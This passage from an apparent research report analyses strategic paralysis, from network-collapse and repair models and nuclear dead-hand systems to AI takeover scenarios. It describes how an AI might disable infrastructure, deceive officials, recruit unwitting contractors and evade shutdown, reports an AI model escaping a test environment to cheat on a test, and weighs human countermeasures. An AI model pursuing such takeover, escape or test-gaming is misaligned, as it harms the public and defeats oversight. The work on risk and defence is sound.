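
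| Nodes lost at random | One network alone | Two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 71% | 64% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

A single network shrinks gradually to nothing as nodes are removed. The interdependent pair still partly works with 38 percent removed but collapses completely at 39 percent. Hubs also protect the pair less than they protect a single network, because a hub with hundreds of links may depend on a node in the other network that has only one link.

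This is the best theoretical argument for Warden's parallel attack. It suggests that hitting electricity and communications together could do far more damage than their separate effects would indicate, and that the attacker might see only modest results until just before the collapse.

The model leaves out backups, such as emergency generators and the manual switches that Ukrainian engineers used in 2015. A collapse near the breaking point also takes many rounds, so if each round takes hours, operators may have time to disconnect the healthy parts. But backups usually run on fuel or batteries, which run out, so the model becomes more realistic the longer the power stays off.

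### Repair

None of these models includes repair. A simple way to add it is to suppose that each day the attacker disables a share *a* of the working nodes, and repair crews restore a share *r* of the broken ones. The network stops changing when the daily losses equal the daily repairs. At that point the working share is

r / (a + r)

Suppose Halvia's crews restore 5 percent of its broken sites each day, so an average repair takes 20 days. If the neighbor disables 10 percent of the working sites each day, the share of sites that work settles at a third. With 60 sites, 20 are then working and 40 are broken, and each day the neighbor disables two and the crews restore two. If the neighbor can disable only 2 percent a day, the working share settles at 71 percent, or about 43 sites.

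The formula does not include the size of the opening attack because it affects only how many working sites Halvia has at first. The daily rates determine how many it ends up with. In the next table, the neighbor disables 90 percent of the sites on the first night and then continues at different rates.

| Days after the first night | Working, no further attacks | Working, 2% disabled a day | Working, 10% disabled a day |
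|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 46% | 42% | 29% |
| 30 | 81% | 64% | 33% |
| 60 | 96% | 71% | 33% |

If the neighbor stops after the first night, half of the sites are working again in about 12 days. Repairs like these are why shock fades when an attack slows down. An air force usually attacks hardest on the first night, when it has surprise, full stocks of missiles and a list of targets it has studied for years. It can rarely keep up that rate on later nights, when repair crews are just starting work.

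Combining the repair formula with the breaking points gives the rate of attack needed to keep a network in pieces. For a single random network with four links per node, the attacker has to hold the working share below 25 percent. If crews restore 5 percent of the broken nodes every day, the attacker has to disable more than 15 percent of the working ones every day. For two interdependent networks, a little over 3 percent a day would be enough. These figures are rough, but they show how much the attacker gains when the target's networks have no backups.

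The model is too pessimistic about Halvia. It assumes that attacks and repairs proceed at constant rates, but Halvia would repair its most important sites first and move others out of reach. It could also find ways to do without some of them, as Olson saw Germany get by with fewer ball bearings. The attacker, meanwhile, may run out of missiles or easy targets.

Other omissions make it too optimistic. Some repairs need a new transformer, and once Halvia has used its spares it may wait many months for another. Crews may need electricity and fuel, so repair can slow down as the damage gets worse. The attacker can also bomb the crews and their depots. If *r* falls to nearly zero, even a weak attack will eventually disable almost everything.

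### Acting without orders

So far a node has counted as useful only if it can communicate. This makes sense for a telephone exchange, but an army unit that is cut off can still be useful if it already knows what to do. Delegated authority gives it permission in advance, so fewer messages have to get through.

The sealed orders in Halvia's brigade safes take effect only if the port is attacked and the brigades have lost contact with the capital. Without the first condition, a broken cable could send the whole army marching, and without the second, the brigades might march while the general staff was trying to hold them back for something else. Iran's mosaic defense relied on similar instructions, while the Iraqi insurgency never had a common headquarters to lose contact with.

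### Nuclear decapitation

Delegation matters most in nuclear forces, because a successful decapitation could in theory save the attacker from retaliation. John Steinbruner, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, thought both superpowers were exposed to this danger. *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems* (Steinbruner 1986) estimated that between 1 and 5 percent of either side's nuclear weapons would be enough to incapacitate the other's command system. Many weapons would survive such an attack, but without the organization needed to use them coherently. In 1985, Scientific American described analysts warning that the United States might be a "paper tiger" for this reason.

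Steinbruner described two conflicting aims. Negative control prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authority, while positive control ensures that an authorized order gets through and that the forces carry it out. In peacetime, negative control comes first, and strict procedures let only a few people give the order. Keeping those procedures in a crisis would let an enemy disarm a country by killing those few people, so the armed forces shift toward positive control. He doubted that any leader could fully direct this shift, because too many units would be making changes at once.

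He also saw a reason for either side to strike first. Both wanted to avoid war, but a government that thought war was unavoidable would want to start it while its own command was still intact. So a command system that is easy to paralyze can make its owner more dangerous in a crisis.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union's answer was a system called Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, wrote that its designers wanted to prevent a sudden nuclear strike from paralyzing the Soviet arsenal. Bruce Blair, a nuclear weapons specialist also at Brookings, interviewed Russians who had designed and operated it. By his account it worked like this:

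1. In a crisis, the general staff sends a radio station near Moscow a message with part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Equipment at the station checks for a break in communications with the general staff and for nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If it detects both, it puts together a launch order and transmits it through a buried antenna to special rockets as far as 600 miles away.
4. These rockets take off and broadcast the order for about 30 minutes as they fly over the missile fields. The nuclear missiles then launch without any help from their crews.

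The Soviets tested this on November 13, 1984. A communications rocket took off from the Kapustin Yar test site and relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual.

Accounts differ on how automatic the system was. Blair described a small team that carried out mechanical procedures. Barrett's RAND paper on accidental nuclear war, *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, says that an officer in a bunker would make the final decision, though with little information beyond the system's own indicators. Western analysts also disagree about how much of the system the Soviets deployed. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reported in 2009 that the system was still in place, at a lower level of alert.

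The United States relied more on people. According to Blair, its commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Such arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. The two conditions are almost the same as Perimeter's and have the same purpose as the two in Halvia's sealed orders.

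These arrangements reverse the third premise of the paralysis argument. Destroying the enemy's leadership is supposed to stop its forces from acting, but here it helps to trigger them. The Soviets kept Perimeter secret, though, so an American president might have ordered a decapitation strike without knowing what it would trigger. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command systems, thought this secrecy was "utter stupidity", according to an essay in West Hawaii Today (2012). Barrett partly defends it, arguing that the most important audience for Perimeter may have been Soviet generals, who would feel less pressure to launch at the first warning of an attack if they were confident they could retaliate later.

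That benefit comes with a risk of error. Barrett warns that a cyberattack on Russian command systems during a crisis could look like part of a nuclear strike, even if the attacker wanted only to disrupt communications. In one of his scenarios, heavy traffic and apparent cyberattacks have already made the links to the bunker unreliable when terrorists set off a nuclear weapon near Moscow. The officer there sees that both of Perimeter's conditions are met and cannot find out who is responsible.

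Requiring two conditions makes such a mistake much less likely. Asteroids explode in the atmosphere with a force of at least one kiloton about eight times a year, but one would have to explode near Moscow during a crisis, just as communications failed. A deliberate attack is more worrying because it could easily combine explosions with jamming or hacking. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that the nuclear command systems of countries other than the old superpowers are also becoming more vulnerable, and that these countries' efforts to protect them could lead to accidental or unauthorized war.

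### What decentralization costs

Units that can fight without central command may still be unable to coordinate. Suppose Halvia's neighbor has landed three brigades at the port and cut all communications. Halvia's eight brigades open their sealed orders and march, as planned, but each chooses its own road and they arrive on different days. Together they would outnumber the neighbor's force by more than two to one. Because they arrive separately, each fights three brigades alone and loses, and the neighbor keeps the port.

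Sealed orders also can't cover everything. If the landing at the port is a feint and the main force comes ashore elsewhere, all eight brigades will march to the wrong place. A general staff with working telephones could redirect them.

Halvia could avoid much of this by distributing its communications as well as its authority. If the brigades could reach one another by several routes, their commanders could agree on a time and place to attack even with the general staff dead. That gives the neighbor a reason to follow Boyd's advice and attack the connections between units, but this is hard against a network like Baran's, which has far more links than it needs.

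## AI takeover scenarios that work by disabling people

Halvia's neighbor wants a port. An AI's aims are harder to guess, so writers on AI takeover have had to ask what it would want from people and what people would lose. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three kinds of loss:

- **Domination** means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they otherwise wouldn't.
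- **Incapacitation** means that people can no longer find food and shelter, form friendships or otherwise build a good life.
- **Disenfranchisement** means that humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilization.

Strategic paralysis comes closest to disenfranchisement, which Bales relates to losing the ability to act with others toward shared ends. Halvia's stranded soldiers still have food and company but no say in what happens to the port. If the telephones work again in two days, they regain it. Paralysis therefore amounts to disenfranchisement only if it lasts or if the attacker uses it to gain something lasting.

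An attack on electricity and water would also incapacitate people, as the bombing of Iraq did in 1991, but domination, like coercion, requires people who can still carry out instructions.

Bales gives two reasons an AI might seek power over people: to use their labor, and to stop them from shutting it down or building a rival. Only the second is a motive for paralysis, and much milder measures might be enough. Governments already keep people away from certain dangerous technologies without disabling society, and an AI might do the same. It might also prefer trade to force, since people would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled.

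The motive also depends on the AI's abilities. A weak system couldn't overpower people, while a very strong one would have little to fear from them and little use for their work. Bales uses the term "Goldilocks zone" for the range between these two, and isn't sure it exists. An AI too strong for this zone could still harm people by taking the resources they live on, if its goals gave it a use for unlimited resources. Bales considers the arguments for such extreme outcomes speculative and is skeptical of them.

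People could also lose power without an attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI replaces human labor and thinking, voting and consumer choice could lose their influence over governments and the economy. This would disenfranchise people, but it would not be paralysis, because the institutions would keep working.

### Three hundred million workers

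Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a well-known argument in 2022 that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. Earlier writers had concentrated on superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, which might invent overwhelming new weapons.

He assumed that training the first such system would take about 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run copies for a total of

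10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

which is about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers. Both inputs are rough estimates for a system arriving around 2036.

Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity, by which he means they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. The methods he suggests include biological weapons, armies of robots, and disabling or taking over most other people's equipment. Because people could switch off the servers if they recognized the danger in time, most of the AIs in his account behave well until they have somewhere safe to run. His argument doesn't require killing people, but it also doesn't show that disabling them would be enough.

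This scenario requires the AIs to act together. Karnofsky thought that spreading AIs across many companies and governments would not protect people if those AIs cooperated against them. But AIs with even slightly different goals might compete, which could give people time to respond. The usual reply is that AIs built by similar methods may have more in common with one another than with humans, though neither side has much evidence.

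### Disabling as a stage or as the whole plan

Some later scenarios treat disabling people as a step toward killing them. In one, AI systems secretly gain control of the leading AI companies, then wait while people automate their factories and armies. By the end, human experts can't tell what is going on because the AIs control what appears on their screens. Killing everyone is then easier than building an economy that runs without people, which the AIs need first because killing power-station workers too early would cut off their electricity.

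Other scenarios rely on disabling alone. An AI might cut off communications, payments, energy and water until large societies broke up into small groups that could no longer make computers or threaten it. This would kill a great many people, though their deaths would not be the aim. The outcome is unlikely to last, because an AI that kept expanding would probably not leave the survivors alone for long, and if it stopped expanding, they might rebuild.

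Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and make recovery part of their definitions. They warn that even an unprecedented disaster doesn't establish any of the three. They call disempowerment permanent only if people lose both their influence over civilization's course and any realistic way to regain it. A scenario that ends with a blackout is therefore incomplete, because people might restore power.

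### What an AI could do with satellites

A 2026 study by a writer with a background in space science examines one kind of disabling attack in detail. It supposes that a superintelligent AI, or a small group using one, gains access to between several hundred and several thousand commercial satellites. The AI has no robots, land or human agents. It can do simple things online, such as contacting people or trading shares. The study grades the results on a three-level scale:

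| Level | Meaning | What the AI could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Temporary chaos or failing services | Widespread, and easy to cause |
| Coercion | Sustained leverage to make people do specific things | Possible, with limits |
| Control | Lasting ability to dictate policy or run key infrastructure | Temporary, and only in some areas |

The AI would cause most of the disruption by interfering with satellite navigation, which guides aircraft and gives mobile phone networks the precise time they need. Such interference, mostly a by-product of wars, already affects more than 1,500 flights a day. The AI could offer to stop in return for concessions, or use images from orbit for blackmail. It would have more trouble controlling what people hear, because satellites carry less than 5 percent of the world's communications. That control would be easier in places that depend on satellite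 television, such as much of sub-Saharan Africa and some Pacific islands.

The study estimates that a complete GPS outage would cost the United States about $1 billion a day, roughly a tenth of its estimate for the Covid-19 pandemic. The GPS figure may be too low. The British government estimated in 2023 that seven days without satellite navigation would cost the UK £7.64 billion, which is more per day than the US figure, though the British economy is about an eighth the size.

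Almost everything that relies on satellites has a backup that could take over within hours to weeks. Stock exchanges keep atomic clocks. One kind stays accurate enough for about three days without GPS, and another for about eight months. The United States has kept 589 radio beacons so that aircraft anywhere over its mainland are within 100 nautical miles of a place where they can land without GPS. Phone networks are less well prepared because operators have been slow to install suitable clocks.

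The author concludes that satellites alone would not be enough for a takeover. Once the AI began causing serious trouble, operators could work out which satellites it was using and shut down or repair the ground stations that control them. Governments could also shoot some down. The AI could not launch replacements, and people could keep moving services to equipment on the ground. In the repair formula used for Halvia's network, the daily rate of attack would fall toward zero while repairs continued. The AI might do better to stay hidden and use what it saw to influence elections or markets, though that would not be paralysis.

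This conclusion depends on the assumption that the AI can use only satellites. The author expects satellites to be more useful in support of other methods, and at first didn't publish the study, partly because a superintelligent AI could kill people with biological or chemical weapons instead.

### Losing control to nobody

In these scenarios an AI gains power as people lose it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. They define control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not certain, and to achieve them reliably. A farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry, so power over the fields is not enough. In their account, control requires four things:

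1. People can set goals and change them.
2. They have a working control loop, which means that they can sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene.
3. They have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Chin and colleagues call this requisite variety.
4. The parts of the system pursue compatible goals.

The second requirement resembles Boyd's OODA loop, though Chin and colleagues take it from engineering and management.

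Suppose Halvia's health ministry wants every hospital to have a week's fuel for its generators. A fuel company uses an AI system to take orders and rewards it for the number it records, so the system starts inventing orders. The ministry can no longer tell which hospitals are running low, and it doesn't have enough trucks to supply them all just in case, so some run out. The ministry has lost control of the fuel supply because its information is wrong and it has too little spare capacity to make up for that. The AI hasn't taken over that control, since it doesn't direct the trucks and its goal has nothing to do with hospitals.

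An AI could cause this kind of loss while being far less capable than a superintelligence. But the definition is broad enough to include airlines losing control of their schedules after CrowdStrike's faulty update, which no AI caused. Chin and colleagues accept that people have long been able to lose control in this sense. They add that control has levels, and people can lose it at one level while keeping it at a higher one. Halvia's ministry can't deliver fuel this week, but it can still decide to buy more trucks or stop using the AI.

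Their account is relevant to paralysis because it doesn't require an attacker with a plan. Many AI systems pursuing unrelated goals could disrupt a society badly enough to stop it from acting as a whole. But because nobody would be trying to exploit the disorder or prevent repairs, people would have a better chance of recovering than after a deliberate attack.

### Rehearsing an attack by runaway AI

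Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four exercises that RAND ran over two months from spring 2025. Each lasted two hours and put 11 to 14 people in the roles of the US president's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. The story had two rounds:

1. A cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.
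2. A week later, the advisers learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed, and some responses ruled out others. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to move forces to head off Chinese action near Taiwan. If a runaway AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before it spread further. Wrongly blaming China in the first week could therefore have made an enemy of the country whose help they most needed.

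The participants also wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines without shutting down everything. But they didn't know which machines those were, or whether the government could coordinate a shutdown with all the companies that make and run them. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications needed to coordinate it. Two groups discussed the role of the public. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for recovery. Ideas for counterattacks ranged from isolating a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can also ruin electronics that people need.

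In this scenario the defenders could do much of the disabling themselves, by hesitating over whom to blame or by switching off systems they depend on. Smith and colleagues report that participants wanted four things in place before such a crisis: trusted communications, backup systems for finance, food and health care, a plan for targeted shutdowns, and a private channel to China.

The exercises provide little evidence about whether an AI could carry out such an attack, because RAND wrote both rounds in advance, including the AI's success in spreading, and ended the story before anyone could see how long the disruption lasted. AI companies now run their own rehearsals. According to an October 2026 *Axios* report, they are preparing for "the day after" a major attack, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water, and they expect one within six to twelve months.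 Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, objects that people in cybersecurity have been predicting such a catastrophe for thirty years, and that the news media treat the scenario itself as evidence of the threat. The objection is fair, but backup water supplies are useful whatever causes an outage.

Senior European officials had some of the same difficulties in exercises about a more familiar threat, criminals using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and they had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was.

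Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that researchers have worked extensively on preventing a loss of control over AI but have said very little about what to do after one. He proposes planning to contain and neutralize the AI while preparing infrastructure and institutions to withstand the damage.

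## How far the military record applies to an AI attacker

Every attacker in the military record had a home country to supply its weapons and people to carry out its orders. An AI acting against humanity would have neither unless it took them over or talked people into helping. But it could copy itself, work without rest and reach computers on every continent at once, which no general staff has been able to do. These differences affect all five premises of the paralysis argument, some in the AI's favor and some against it.

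The evidence about existing AI systems mostly concerns hacking. Nobody has seen an AI deceive a whole government, keep a power grid running without human help or survive a determined effort to remove it, so claims about those things rest on assumed abilities.

### Many governments, few networks

Halvia has one president and one military telephone exchange, but an AI attacking humanity would face nearly 200 governments with no shared capital. Disabling the American command system would not stop India's, so an AI that wanted to leave nobody able to organize against it would have to succeed almost everywhere.

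The networks that connect these governments have fewer vital points. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer 2025), a RAND study, lists places where people could cut off a dangerous AI, but an AI could attack the same places. Undersea cables carry more than 99 percent of internet traffic between continents. The largest exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, are in a handful of buildings. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest, along with key groups of cables, would probably disrupt most of the world's internet traffic.

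But Vermeer also counts more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 cables, as well as satellites and the private networks of large technology companies. He thinks it would be impossible to physically disconnect all of this quickly enough to be useful. An attack could cut off some regions and badly slow communications elsewhere, but many countries could still communicate with one another.

Shared software gives a hacker wider reach than bombers had, because the same flaw can exist in hospitals, banks and ministries all over the world. The CrowdStrike outage showed that people recover quickly from such a failure if they have other equipment that still works. To disable that equipment too, an AI would need flaws in several unrelated systems at the same time.

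To stay switched on, however, an AI might only have to stop the people who could switch it off, rather than all of humanity. If it runs in 20 data centers, its main targets are the staff there, the companies that supply their power and the officials who could order a shutdown. That makes the first premise much easier to satisfy. But many others could replace those people, because an army unit that knows nothing about AI can still cut a power line.

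### Knowledge from the inside

Bomber planners had to work out from photographs how a factory or a headquarters functioned. An AI already running inside an organization's systems could read the maintenance records and see who takes over when a manager is away. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang et al., 2026) describes an AI that would monitor a target continuously and keep several ways in, so that a repair would never shut it out completely. Continuous monitoring would prevent the outdated target lists that hampered Russia in 2022.

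AI systems can already do parts of the job. Just Security reports that leading models scored near zero on expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 and reached 60 percent by late that year. A team of AI agents came second in a comparison with ten human professionals on a university network of 8,000 computers. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the agents available by April 2026 had also made hacking much more accessible to people without special expertise. In RAND's earlier study, people with AI tools had almost never succeeded at the harder tasks.

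None of this shows that an AI could map a whole country. Paper records, hand-operated valves and a farmer's spare generator may not appear on any network. The AI would also have to predict how people would use them.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) gives three reasons why cyberattacks have rarely had strategic effects. Attackers could not predict the results with confidence, government secrecy rules hindered them, and they had too few experts. He expects AI to help most with the shortage of experts. An AI acting on its own could also ignore the secrecy rules, but it would still have to predict the results.

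An AI that had read millions of private messages might predict people's reactions better than Russia's planners did in Ukraine. But messages written in ordinary times are weak evidence of what the people who wrote them would do in a catastrophe, and the AI could not stage a catastrophe in advance to test its predictions.

### Cut off, or misled

The military record may understate the risk that damage at a few points stops the whole from acting, which is the third premise. One reason is that a software attack gives people much less to see. Ukrainian units that lost contact with headquarters could see Russian tanks on the road, but if a Halvian brigade's telephones go dead, its commander can't tell whether the cause is a storm, the neighbor or an AI. Sealed orders to defend the port are useless against an enemy in a data center, and following them might start a war with the neighbor.

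An AI might also leave the telephones working and use them to deceive people. Chin and colleagues count distorted, vague and late information among the ways people can lose control of a situation. By altering reports and imitating a general's voice, an AI could get all eight brigades to guard the wrong coast. Existing systems can already imitate a voice. The scenario also assumes that an AI could keep thousands of organizations deceived at once, which would be difficult because people who meet in person can compare what they have heard.

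On the other hand, people need little coordination to hurt an AI that depends on a few buildings. A few technicians can disconnect a data center, far fewer people than the brigades it takes to hold a port. Governments could authorize the technicians in advance to do this if a specified alarm sounded and the technicians couldn't reach anyone in charge. AI companies are also building emergency stops, though according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

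Nuclear forces might also act without orders from the capital, but that would be a terrible way to resist. The missiles would hit another country, whose people had done nothing, and would probably leave many copies of the AI running. A nuclear war would still destroy power grids and chip factories, so an AI that needed these would have a strong reason to leave nuclear command systems alone. The most heavily armed governments would then keep some of their communications.

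### Machine speed against repair

An air force can rarely keep up the pace of its first night of attacks. Bahrami and colleagues argue that AI could remove this limit. If an AI did damage faster than people could repair it, the backlog would grow, and failures that engineers could fix one at a time would become effectively permanent.

Their worst case combines three kinds of attack:

- The AI keeps finding new flaws as defenders close the old ones.
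- It quietly corrupts backups for weeks, so that restoring a system brings back bad data.
- It makes machines damage themselves.

The third is physically possible. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, engineers destroyed a 27-ton generator by repeatedly connecting it to the grid out of step. The largest transformers take 18 months to three years to replace. But the test used one specially prepared machine, and an AI doing this across a region's grid remains theoretical. Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that the public record contains no complete example of a strategic cyber campaign run with AI.

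Hackers reportedly linked to Israel disabled about 80 percent of Iran's gas stations in October 2021 and about 70 percent in December 2023. Iran had 26 months between the attacks to improve its defenses, so the second attack's success is good evidence that victims don't always fix their weaknesses. But with so long a gap, the two attacks are poor evidence that an attacker can keep up a rapid series of attacks.

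The best example so far of an AI attacking at machine speed was an accident. Maschmeyer's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, describes how an OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test. The model carried out 17,600 actions in four days, or about one every 20 seconds. Hugging Face quickly detected it with its own AI agents because so much indiscriminate activity was easy to notice.

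An AI that attacks thousands of times a day may still do little damage. Suppose it makes 4,400 attempts a day to disable Halvia's 60 essential sites. Each disabled site takes ten days to repair, and crews can finish two repairs a day. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the AI disables 4.4 sites a day and could stop all 60 in less than a month. If only one in 10,000 succeeds, the crews keep up, and about four sites are out of action at any time. Halvia can therefore survive an extremely fast attacker if it detects and blocks enough of the attempts.

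In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, Maschmeyer (2026) expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because current models are bad at the deception attackers rely on and good at finding the patterns in large amounts of data that defenders look for. His argument assumes that organizations install patches promptly and that future AI systems will have much the same weaknesses as today's language models. Most takeover scenarios assume an AI without those weaknesses, so his evidence can't rule those scenarios out.

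Bahrami and colleagues think attackers have the advantage for now. An attacker needs only one way in and can use AI without restrictions, while defenders have to follow rules on buying and testing software. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 86 percent and repaired 68 percent of the flaws that the organizers had planted in 54 million lines of code. These results are impressive, but defenders still have to install the repairs safely.

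The Hugging Face case supports both sides, because the model broke in and the company caught it. The model was trying to pass a test, so the case is weak evidence about an AI that meant to stay hidden for months. Such an AI could avoid attention by acting less often, but it would give up much of its speed. Running many copies doesn't remove this problem, because copies of the same model may leave similar traces, and a defender who learns to recognize one might recognize the rest. Maschmeyer suggests that this could push attackers to put everything into one massive strike. Such a strike would resemble the opening night of Warden's air campaign, and the defender would begin repairs the next morning.

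People can also fall back on manual work, as Ukraine's power engineers did, which spares them from having to find every flaw first.

### What an AI could do with the interval

In most military cases with a lasting result, soldiers took the territory or a local government carried out the attacker's terms. An AI with no robots or human helpers cannot occupy anything. This is the biggest gap in the argument that an AI could take over by paralysis, unless the AI needs much less than an army does.

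An hour of confusion that would be useless to Halvia's neighbor could let an AI spread to computers the AI's owners don't control. If a model's files take up one terabyte, a connection of 10 gigabits a second can copy them in under 15 minutes. But the copies need suitable chips, electricity and somebody to replace what breaks, and building a chip factory takes years. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step toward catastrophe does not establish the whole path. The warning applies here because an AI that can escape in an hour might still be unable to hold power for a decade.

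An AI attacker could try to recruit people without telling them what their work was for. The Chinese hackers who used Claude in 2025 pretended to work for a security company and divided their operation into small tasks that looked harmless. An AI could similarly hire one contractor to install servers and another to deliver fuel. Existing systems can send such messages and might fool some people. But it is only an assumption that an AI could manage thousands of workers for years while governments search for whoever is paying them.

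Paralyzing a society would also make it hard for an AI to use human labor, because its contractors need working telephones, fuel for their trucks and a bank that can pay them. The AI would probably do better to recruit its helpers long before an attack, or not to attack at all.

### An attacker on the same grid

An AI in a data center would depend on the grid it was trying to disable, whereas the bombers that attacked the Leuna fuel plant did not run on fuel from Leuna. Data centers have emergency generators, but these need refueling in a long blackout, and fuel deliveries depend on roads, refineries and drivers. Replacements for failed chips come from a small number of factories, which rely on suppliers in many countries.

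Vermeer assumes a rogue AI that can survive without human maintenance, which no current system can do. If an AI that still needed that maintenance paralyzed all of industrial society, it would eventually stop running too.

An AI attacker could spare the infrastructure it needed. Russia had a similar reason for sparing Ukraine's power stations at first. According to Bahrami and colleagues, the hackers who attacked Iran's gas stations in 2021 also chose to leave some of them working. An AI could keep the power on around its own data centers, but the lights would help people find them. It would also have to spare the engineers who maintain the equipment, along with the shops and water supply that those engineers and their families use.

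This dependence makes a total blackout an unlikely plan for any AI that wants to keep running, although an AI that made a mistake or didn't care about its own survival might still cause one. An attack on a few decision-makers is more plausible. If an AI later had robots that could run mines, factories and power stations, it would lose this reason for restraint, but it would also have less reason to fear people and might not need to paralyze them.

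### Withdrawing help

An AI could also disrupt a society by refusing to work. Armies do not usually run essential services in an enemy country, such as hospitals, before a war, so the closest precedents are strikes and embargoes. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that as essential services come to rely on advanced AI, its failure could disrupt many of them at once. For similar reasons, Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that governments should make resilience central to their AI strategies.

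Suppose Halvia's railway used to employ 200 dispatchers and now has 30, because an AI system does most of the work. If the system stops, the 30 dispatchers can handle about 15 percent of the old traffic until the railway trains more. The AI doesn't have to break into anything to cause this, so Halvia's engineers have no intruder to find or flaw to patch.

Hugging Face ran into a small, unintended version of this when it lost a service during an emergency. Its staff tried to analyze the break-in with Anthropic's models, but safeguards against hacking blocked the work, so they switched to Chinese models that anyone can download.

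Halvia's railway would have a fallback only if it had prepared one earlier, for example by keeping an older program installed, buying a second system from another company or having its dispatchers practice without the AI. Withdrawal is most dangerous when one model does the same job everywhere and nobody remembers how to do that job. Even then, once the AI stopped working, people would start replacing it, and it would lose much of its influence. Threatening to stop might achieve more, but that would be coercion rather than paralysis.

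### Paralyzing an AI

People might themselves have to use paralysis against an AI that had spread around the world. Vermeer considers three responses that the United States could in theory carry out alone and at short notice.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, where they produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. The strongest part of each pulse would cover about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometers, would take about 150 explosions. A building with metal walls and no windows can weaken the pulse tenfold, so many data centers might survive while the power grids around them failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

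Another is to shut down the internet, which the United States could attempt in several ways:

| Method | What it would take | How an AI might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that tell networks where to send data | Control of nearly all the largest network operators, most of them probably outside the United States | Set up new routes through smaller or private networks |
| Shut down the root servers that help computers look up website names | Control of 12 organizations, nine of them based in the United States | Use numerical addresses or stored copies of the directory |
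| Disconnect exchange points and cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Use satellites, private links and whatever connections remain |

Vermeer thinks the DNS root servers might be the most practical target, though many lookups would keep working for about a day. Website names are mainly a convenience for people, so an AI might barely need them.

The last option is to release simpler AI programs that would multiply and use up the rogue AI's computing power, or find and delete its copies. These tools are speculative, and people could lose control of them too.

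An internet shutdown would at best contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy, without the internet to coordinate the search, and any copy they missed could spread again once they restored the connection. The fifth premise would then apply to the people instead of the AI, because they would have to turn a temporary stoppage into a lasting result. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread, and that preventing this situation is far more important.

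He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center, and thinks these would probably work better when people know what to target. Today's most capable models need large data centers, so for now people have the easier target. They would lose that advantage if a capable AI could run on ordinary computers scattered around the world.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Governments could also act before anyone finished building a dangerous AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one country tried to dominate the others with advanced AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by hacking and then, if that failed, by bombing data centers. Fear of sabotage would discourage every country from trying. Hendrycks and his coauthors thought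 the great powers were already in roughly this position and should make it more stable.

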